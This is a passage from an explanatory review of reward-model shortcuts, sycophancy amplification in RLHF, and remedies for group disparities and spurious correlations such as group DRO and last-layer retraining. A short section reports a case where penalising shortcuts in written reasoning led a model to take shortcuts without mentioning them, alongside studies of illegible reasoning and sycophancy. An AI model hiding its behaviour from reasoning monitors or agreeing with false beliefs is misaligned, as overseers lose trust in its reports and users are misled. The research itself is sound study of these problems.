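The paper also derives the smallest change to RLHF that prevents amplification. It subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the 60:40 example the amount is 0.41, which cancels the raters' preference and leaves agreement at 20%. The correction does not remove the sycophancy that the reference model already had. To apply it, developers would need to detect agreement reliably and know which beliefs are false. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this correction, but they cite earlier work in which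 a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

### Shortcuts in reward models

Reward models learn other shortcuts too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and language models acting as judges preferred structured answers in 89.5% of comparisons and longer ones in 60.1%. A small amount of data can create such a preference. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), a reward model favoured answers with lists 51% of the time, rising to 77.5% after researchers added comparisons that favoured lists, which made up 0.7% of the training data.

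*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that subtracting an unwanted cue from the reward score can shift a model's reliance to a different cue. For example, suppose half of a model's answers are long and cautious and half are short and confident. The reward model gives one point for length and one for confidence, so both kinds score the same and training leaves the split unchanged. If the developer removes the point for length, confident answers score one point higher, and training at β = 0.5 raises their share to 88%, whether or not they are correct. Testing the reward model for length bias would not reveal this problem.

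Lamparth and colleagues observed something similar when they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a penalty on length. Its answers became shorter but also overconfident, and it answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Overconfidence may not account for all the lost accuracy, because short answers also leave less room for reasoning. The experiment used one small language model and one reward model, so it shows that one bias can replace another but not how often this happens.

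Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or goes too far, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Training shifts the model towards answers that the fixed set may barely contain, and the damage appears only in those answers. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out that the bias had moved elsewhere. They recommend optimising at least two models against the corrected reward, then reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

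Correcting one cue at a time also requires developers to know which cues to look for. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a reward model designed to avoid this. CausalRM divides its internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the score from the first part only. An additional network is trained to predict the raters' choices from the second part, while the representation is adjusted to make that network fail. Information that doesn't help to predict the raters' choices should therefore end up in the second part. The paper reports that CausalRM is less sensitive to length and sycophancy. But if raters do favour agreement, agreement helps to predict their choices, and this objective doesn't keep it out of the first part.

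### Training on ties

Developers can also change the comparisons. More comparisons from the same source would contain the same shortcuts, but ties can counteract them. A tie is a pair of answers that are equally good but differ in a shortcut feature, such as length. Each answer counts as the winner half the time. If m is the difference between the two answers' scores, the average loss on the tie is

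−½ × [ln σ(m) + ln σ(−m)],

where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). This loss is 0.69 when m = 0 and 1.13 when m = 2, so training pushes the two scores together.

In *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya, Matlia and colleagues work out which ties are most useful in DPO, where an answer's score is β × ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) and β again sets the strength of the pull towards the reference model. The push from a tie is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the difference between the two answers' scores. It is zero when the scores are equal, grows with the difference and then levels off. One rule is therefore to choose the ties with the largest difference, which takes little compute because it requires only running the model and its reference on both answers.

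A more exact rule also estimates how the rest of the model will adjust, because some ties can increase reliance on shortcuts. This rule requires the slope and curvature of the loss, which take a lot of computation for a large model. In tests on simple models, neural networks and language models, the selected ties reduced reliance on shortcuts about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ones.

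Moya and colleagues make ties by altering the preferred answer so that the shortcut changes but the quality stays about the same. This is easier for length or formatting than for sycophancy, where removing the agreement usually changes what the answer claims. Ties that vary only in length provide no direct evidence about confidence, so a developer who uses them should still check for the kind of substitution Lamparth and colleagues describe.

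### Solutions that are hard to follow

For mathematics problems, developers can replace the raters with a reward for a correct final answer. This avoids the raters' biases, but a correct solution then earns the same reward whether it is clear or obscure. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that training only for correct answers to school mathematics problems can make the written solutions harder to check. When they also rewarded solutions that a smaller model could verify, people with limited time became better at checking them.

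Later work distinguishes the final answer from the reasoning that a model writes before it. Jose (2025) examined 14 models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* and found that many wrote hard-to-read reasoning followed by readable answers. Scoring the reasoning directly also carries a risk. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported that a training penalty for shortcuts had accidentally covered a model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts less openly but more often took them without mentioning them.

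## Remedies for group disparities and shortcuts

Remedies for classifiers are easier to check than penalties on written reasoning, because researchers can measure each group's error rate before and after applying them. Developers can change how the objective averages losses, limit the difference in error rates between groups, retrain part of the network, or choose a different model with similar accuracy.

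### Reweighting

The simplest way to change the averaging is to multiply each example's loss by a weight. If the weight is one divided by the group's share of the data, every group contributes equally to the total. For the speech recogniser's training set, the weights are about 1.05 for recordings of native speakers and 20 for those of non-native speakers. In the single-number example, where 90% of users need +1 and 10% need −1, weighting the two groups equally moves the minimum under squared error from θ = 0.8 to θ = 0.

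Developers can also sample from each group equally often, or discard examples until all the groups are the same size. Discarding can waste most of the data. The smallest of the four Waterbirds groups has 56 images, so a balanced subset keeps only 224 of 4,795. Even so, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) that reweighting and discarding did about as well as more complicated methods and trained faster.

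Equal weights do not guarantee equal losses. In the earlier linear example, two groups had losses of 0.22 and 0.44. The groups were the same size, so reweighting by size would change nothing. To bring both losses to 0.34, the developer would have to give the first group a weight of 0.41 and the second 0.59, which cannot be worked out from the group sizes.

### Minimising the highest group loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, finds the weights during training. Its goal is

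min over θ of max over g of R_g(θ),

where R_g(θ) is the loss of group g. The inner maximum equals the highest value that q₁R₁ + … + q_mR_m can take when the weights q are non-negative and add up to 1, since that sum is highest when all the weight is on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore update the weights and the parameters in turn:

1. Multiply each q_g by exp(η_q × loss of group g), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
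2. Change θ by −η_θ × (the slope of the weighted loss).

Here η_q and η_θ are step sizes. In the single-number example, training might start at θ = 0.8, where the loss is 0.04 for the majority and 3.24 for the minority, and each group has a weight of 0.5. With η_q = 0.5, the first step multiplies the majority's weight by 1.02 and the minority's by 5.05, and rescaling gives 0.17 and 0.83. The weighted loss now has a slope of 2.93, so with η_θ = 0.1 the second step moves θ to 0.51. If later steps move θ below 0, the majority has the higher loss and starts to regain weight.

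Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, the average of the model's parameters θ over T training steps approaches the best solution with an error proportional to 1/√T. Their algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. It was also more stable than an earlier algorithm that always picked the group with the worst loss.

A developer who knew the right fixed group weights could minimize the weighted average loss instead of the worst-group loss, but for neural networks such weights may not exist. Suppose training can reach three models. The first has losses of 0 and 1 on the two groups, the second has 1 and 0, and the third has 0.6 on both. The third has the lowest worst-group loss, but reweighting never selects it. For any pair of weights adding up to 1, its weighted average is 0.6, while one of the other two models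 has a weighted average of 0.5 or less.

Reweighting did nearly as well as group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA but failed on MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task. Worst-group accuracy there was 66.4% with ordinary average-loss training, 64.8% with reweighting and 77.7% with group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues think reweighting put too much emphasis on the rare group at the expense of others.

### Overfitting of small groups

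A large network can fit every training example in every group. All the group losses are then close to zero, so there is almost nothing to gain from reducing the highest one. Reweighting has the same problem, because a near-zero loss multiplied by 20 is still close to zero.

Sagawa and colleagues found that strong weight decay solves much of this problem by preventing a perfect fit. The table gives worst-group test accuracy on CelebA.

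| | Ordinary average | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weight decay | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight decay | 37.8% | 86.7% |

Neither change helped by itself, but together they added almost 46 percentage points. This is an extreme case of the interaction between causes described earlier. Stopping training early worked about as well as strong weight decay. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped but stronger weight decay did not.

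A model can still do worse on new examples from small groups. In the Waterbirds model with strong weight decay, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test images for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss during training, where n is the group's size. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the group of 56 and 0.03 for the group of 3,498, so training gives the small group more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. Doubling C overcompensated and made the model do worse on the larger groups.

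### When nobody has recorded the groups

Companies often don't know their users' first language or ethnicity. Hashimoto and colleagues protect unknown groups by considering every way of reweighting the examples, up to a limit. The weights must average 1, and the average of (weight − 1)² must be at most r. The robust loss is the highest average loss that any such weights can produce. For a group with a share α of the data, they prove that

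group loss ≤ robust loss with r = (1/α − 1)².

The bound holds because the permitted weightings include one that counts only the group's members. For a group with a 10% share, the formula gives r = 81. This is larger than necessary, since giving each member a weight of 10 and everyone else a weight of 0 requires only r = 9. A developer needs to know the smallest share worth protecting, but not who belongs to the group.

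In practice, training minimises the average of max(loss − η, 0)², where the developer chooses the cut-off η. Examples with a loss below η have no influence, and the others have more influence the further their loss exceeds η. In the single-number example with absolute error, minimising the ordinary average gives θ = 1 and leaves the minority with a loss of 2. With η = 0.9, the robust method gives θ = 0.08, so the majority's loss is 0.92 and the minority's is 1.08.

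The robust method kept an accuracy of about 80% in the earlier simulation of users who leave, where ordinary training eventually failed the minority. When the minority was only 1% of the data, its accuracy was still 75%.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method on people, using software that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained simple models on 366,361 tweets, some in African-American English and the rest in Standard American English. They applied two training methods to each of five mixtures of the dialects, producing ten systems. A thousand online workers each retyped ten tweets in one dialect with the help of one system, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it.

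The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user population would change over time. The robust method raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share of users who would stay from 0.70 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for the majority dialect. Unexpectedly, the minority ended up more satisfied than the majority. The workers' comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, which the training loss did not capture. The trial is weaker evidence about retention than about satisfaction, because nobody left the service. The researchers also assigned the dialects, so the workers did not necessarily speak them.

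### Noisy examples that look like a minority

A method that gives more influence to high losses can treat recording errors as the needs of a real minority. Suppose every user needs +1, but a fault has recorded 10% of the answers as −1. These data are identical to those in the example with a real minority, so the robust method again gives θ = 0.08. Every user now has a loss of 0.92, whereas minimizing the ordinary average loss would have given everyone the right answer.

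Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their method conflicts with classical robust statistics, because it concentrates on the outliers that classical methods discard. They leave open whether an algorithm can both protect unknown groups and resist bad data. They also consider the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and criminal justice, because the people it protects may not be the groups known to suffer discrimination.

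Group labels reduce, but do not eliminate, the problem of giving extra weight to mislabeled examples. Labeling errors scattered across groups raise every group's loss by a similar amount. But if one accent's recordings are transcribed unusually carelessly, group DRO will keep adding weight to them, even though no model could predict their faulty labels.

### Limits on error rates

Fairness constraints keep the ordinary average but restrict which models training may choose. For example, a bank could minimise its average loss subject to

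|false negative rate in group A − false negative rate in group B| ≤ ε.

Training often replaces a strict limit on the gap between groups with a penalty, minimising the average loss plus λ times the gap. A larger λ gives a smaller gap.

In the earlier loan example, the bank missed 20% of defaulters in group A and 50% in group B, with 200 mistakes per 1,000 applicants in each. It could lower group B's false negative rate to 20% by refusing 480 of that group's 800 low-risk applicants at random. That would catch 96 more defaulters but turn away 384 people who would have repaid, adding 288 mistakes. It could instead raise group A's rate to 50% by approving about 188 of that group's 500 high-risk applicants at random, which would add only about 113 mistakes.

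A procedure that minimises mistakes under the limit chooses the option with fewer mistakes. The gap closes, accuracy in group A falls from 80% to 69%, and nobody in group B receives a better decision. Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down: making groups equal by making the better-served group worse off.

In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) trained networks on CelebA with penalties of different strengths on the gap in true positive rates between men and women. As the gap shrank, accuracy fell both overall and for the worst-served group. Many of the other fairness methods they tested also lowered accuracy for every group, with the largest falls in the groups that had been doing best.

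Zietlow and colleagues explain this using the same division of error into noise, bias and variance as Chen and colleagues. A large network fits the training images almost perfectly, so the gap on those images is already close to zero. The gap on new images comes from variance, which a limit on training errors does not capture. Making the model less accurate can still reduce the gap, since a classifier that guesses at random has the same true positive rate in every group. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that some penalties work roughly this way, by adding noise to the gradients.

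The argument does not apply to all constraints. A simple model of noisy tabular data makes many errors on its training examples, and those errors reasonably predict its errors on new data. For large networks, Zietlow and colleagues recommend measuring the accuracy of the worst-served group instead of the gap between groups. They also tried to reduce the variance by using held-out images to find the worst-performing group and an image generator to make new training examples for it. This was the only method they tested that improved accuracy for the disadvantaged groups.

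Minimising the highest group loss does not reward levelling down, because harming the better-served group does not lower that loss. This method can still harm that group as a side effect of helping the other, as it does at θ = 0.

### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a classifier turns the network's internal features into a score for each label. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network to minimize average loss, then replace only the last layer with a new one fitted to a small data set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The new layer is a logistic regression, so fitting it takes minutes. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%.

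That result suggests that the network had learned to recognise birds but that its last layer relied too heavily on the background. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by placing the test birds on a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy for networks whose last layer they had not retrained.

| Training images in which the background matches the bird | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
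|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any images of waterbirds on land could recognise a waterbird when the background was removed. These networks had already been trained on millions of other photographs, which could explain why they had good features for birds. The researchers therefore trained other networks from scratch on images with a simple digit in the top half and a picture that was harder to classify in the bottom half.

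When the digit at the top of each training image always matched the label, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. A new classifier fitted to their internal features could still identify the lower picture accurately if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. When the digit matched the label in only 99% of the training images, the new classifier could identify all three kinds of picture. The earlier layers therefore usually keep the stable feature, but they may lose it if it is much harder to learn than the shortcut and no training example contradicts the shortcut.

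Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard useful information before the last layer. They fit a new classifier to features selected from all the layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests.

Some biases also depend on layers before the last one. Image classifiers tend to classify an object by its texture when texture and shape conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer of one such network on images with altered textures, and the share of conflicts in which it classified by shape rose from 21% to 34%. Training a whole network on those images gave a share of 81%.

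For Waterbirds, these experiments locate the fault more precisely than comparing finished models could. Training to minimize average log-loss produced good enough features, but the last layer gave the background too much weight. Retraining that layer works better on held-out images than on the original training images.

### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

Methods differ in how many group labels they need. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. It uses group labels only on the validation data, which developers set aside for choosing settings.

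*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods that need no group labels. ExMap maps the parts of each image that influenced the prediction, then groups images with similar maps. The paper's own method, neural classification trees, splits each class into examples the network gets right and examples it gets wrong, and gives each part its own output.

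The table gives worst-group accuracy, followed by average accuracy.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | None | 63.7% / 97.0% | 47.8% / 94.9% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Ordinary average | None | 74.9% / 98.1% | 46.9% / 95.3% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Reweighting | Training and validation | 88.0% / 95.1% | 83.3% / 92.9% | Sagawa and colleagues |
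| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% / 93.5% | 88.9% / 92.9% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% / 93.3% | 81.1% / 88.0% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 92.9% / 94.2% | 88.3% / 91.3% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| ExMap | None | 92.5% / 96.0% | 84.4% / 91.8% | Garg and colleagues |
| Neural classification trees | None | 88.0% / 92.8% | 86.1% / 88.4% | Garg and colleagues |

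Every remedy greatly improves accuracy on the worst-performing group but lowers average accuracy by a few points. Some of that loss is unavoidable because the average reflects the mix of groups in the training data, where the background helps predict the label.

Small differences in the table mean little. The two rows for the ordinary average differ by 11 points on Waterbirds, although the kind of network and the objective are the same. Garg and colleagues also copied many of their comparison figures from earlier papers. They list last-layer retraining at 96.7% average accuracy on Waterbirds, while Kirichenko and colleagues report 94.2%.

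### Finding the minority by its fragility

Methods without group labels need another sign that an example belongs to a minority, such as the network misclassifying it. Suppose the shortcut matches the label in 95% of examples, and an early version of the network follows the shortcut 98% of the time. The network misclassifies 98% of the minority, where the shortcut doesn't match the label, and 2% of the majority. Garg and colleagues calculate that the minority, 5% of the data, makes up about 72% of the errors.

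This sign disappears once the network has fitted every training example, so developers have to stop training the first network at the right moment, and they usually need group labels to identify that moment. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposes a sign that works after training. The network classifies most waterbirds by a shared rule about water, but it has to memorise the few on land, and a memorised answer should be more fragile. Kumar therefore blurred every training image and recorded whether the prediction changed.

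The prediction changed for about 70% of the birds on mismatched backgrounds, compared with 7% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar then split each class by whether the prediction had changed and trained a new network, sampling equally from the four sets.

| Waterbirds test accuracy | Ordinary average | Sets found by blurring | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land (the worst group) | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
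| Landbirds on water | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Overall | 85.8% | 88.9% | 92.3% |

The method recovered most of the benefit of true labels for the worst group, even though 293 of the 462 images it flagged came from the majority. About half of the flagged waterbirds were on land, which was enough for the new sampling to raise that group's share of the training data from 1% to about 13%. The flagged landbirds included more false alarms, and the share of landbirds on water rose only from 4% to about 9%. This may be why accuracy on landbirds on water improved by just 3 points.

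Kumar tested one data set, with one training run per method and one blur strength. The blurring method could fail on data with many wrong labels, since a network also has to memorise mislabelled photographs and blurring would probably flag them.

In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) look for signs of shortcuts by measuring the distance between an example's internal features and the average for each class. For example, a waterbird on land may be closer to the average landbird than to the average waterbird. They report that worst-group accuracy was 20% higher on average than with ordinary training. Their theory requires a strong shortcut; in the simplest case, ignoring noise, a shortcut that matches the label 90% of the time must be at least 1.12 times as large as the stable feature.

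*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) selects better training data instead of changing the training procedure. Fazla and Hashemi show that common scores for how hard an image is to learn change a great deal when the background is removed, so a common bird in an unusual place can be scored as hard to learn. They train one network to learn the shortcut and another to learn what the first one misses, which gives each image separate scores for its background and its bird. Ordinary training on the selected 10% of Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33%. The losses described earlier that even out the margins also need no group labels during training.

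### Dependence on validation data

Developers have to choose the weight decay, the learning rate and when to stop training. If they choose by average accuracy, they may pick a model that uses the shortcut, so most methods choose by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels matter more for this choice than for training. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that developers who have such labels should use them to train the model as well as to choose its settings, as last-layer retraining does.

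Both approaches assume that the validation data contain enough examples from the minority group. Standard benchmarks include plenty of them. The Waterbirds validation set, for example, has as many birds on mismatched backgrounds as on matching ones. But if a hospital's validation set contains only ten patients from a minority group, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 13 points, which is too large to show whether one model is 5 points better than another.

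Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested remedies under these harder conditions, using small training and validation sets that both contained a strong shortcut. For methods that need group labels, they ran one version with true labels and another with labels from a program that clusters maps of what influenced each prediction.

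The program performed poorly on complex features and very small groups, and the shortage of minority examples made the choice of settings unreliable. Methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining.

The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation. An image generator alters each picture just enough to change the model's answer. An expert, or a trusted model, then judges whether the right answer has changed too. For example, if darkening a watermark changes the model's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling", the right answer is still "not smiling", and the altered picture is added to the training data with that label. This can create minority examples even when the original data have none.

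The study is less independent than a reproducibility study might be, because Bender helped develop the winning method. The researchers also applied group DRO to a model that was already biased, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used it to fine-tune networks that had not yet learned the task. The findings on validation data apply more broadly, because every method tuned on a few minority examples has the same problem.

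### When removing a shortcut is possible

No method can remove a shortcut if the data don't distinguish it from a stable feature. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and use γ to measure how much the shortcut's relation to the label varies between environments. If γ is zero, the stable feature can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data.

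Identification becomes possible when the data sources vary enough. In a simplified setting, the number of examples needed is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures how much the sources differ. Suppose red digits count as +1 and green ones as −1. If 90% of the images of the digit 1 are red in one collection and 80% in another, their average colours are 0.8 and 0.6, a difference of 0.2. If the shares are 90% and 10%, the difference is 1.6, eight times larger, so a developer would need about one sixty-fourth as many examples. This calculation only illustrates the scaling, because the theory assumes linear relations and bell-shaped data. It suggests that developers should look for a few very different sources of data before they collect more from similar ones.

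Zhou and colleagues also describe cases in which the data are sufficient but no efficient algorithm can find the stable feature. An exhaustive search would succeed but take exponential time. This result assumes that a related problem is hard, and it concerns worst cases they constructed, so it does not show that ordinary image data are this hard.

### Less discriminatory models

A developer can also keep the same objective, train many models, and choose the one with the smallest disparity between groups among those that are nearly equally good, called the Rashomon set. In the earlier example, a bank that trained only the postcode model would not know that an equally accurate model had the same error rate in both groups.

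Searching many models for the one with the smallest gap tends to make the chosen model look better than it is. Suppose the bank tests its models on 800 people from one group and 200 from the other, with error rates near 20%. The measured gap then has a standard error of about 3 points. If 100 models had the same true gap and independent measurement errors, the best would look about 8 points better than it really was. Testing the models on the same people makes their measurement errors related, so the overestimate would usually be smaller, but the bank should still test its choice on new applicants.

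*Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) develops a test of whether an existing model is on the frontier, meaning that no other model is better. One model is better than another if it lowers at least one group's error or the gap between the two groups' errors, without raising any of the three. The test uses a sample of data and accounts for sampling error.

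This ordering does not rule out levelling down. Under this definition, a model with error rates of 42% in both groups is not worse than one with 20% and 40%, because its gap is smaller. The test also takes the loss and the inputs as given. The health-care algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness could have been on the frontier for predicting costs, and only a different label would have fixed it.

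Such a search can matter in court. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is deliberately treating people differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, which is disproportionate harm to a protected group regardless of intent. A bank that randomly approved high-risk applicants from only one racial group would risk a claim of disparate treatment. Choosing one model for everyone avoids using each applicant's group in the decision.

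In a disparate-impact case over hiring, as Liu and Molinari describe it, the job applicant first shows the impact. The employer can then argue that business necessity justifies the process. The applicant can respond by showing that this justification is faulty, or that another practice would meet the same need with less disparate impact. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as amended in 1991, contains this rule for employment. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The order did not remove applicants' own right to sue under Title VII, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

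The European Union's closest equivalent is indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. An equally accurate model with a smaller disparity would be evidence that the original was not necessary.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not explicitly require anyone to search for such a model. It does require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases and take steps to reduce them. Under strict conditions, it also lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. Without data on ethnic origin, a provider may be unable to measure disparities between ethnic groups.
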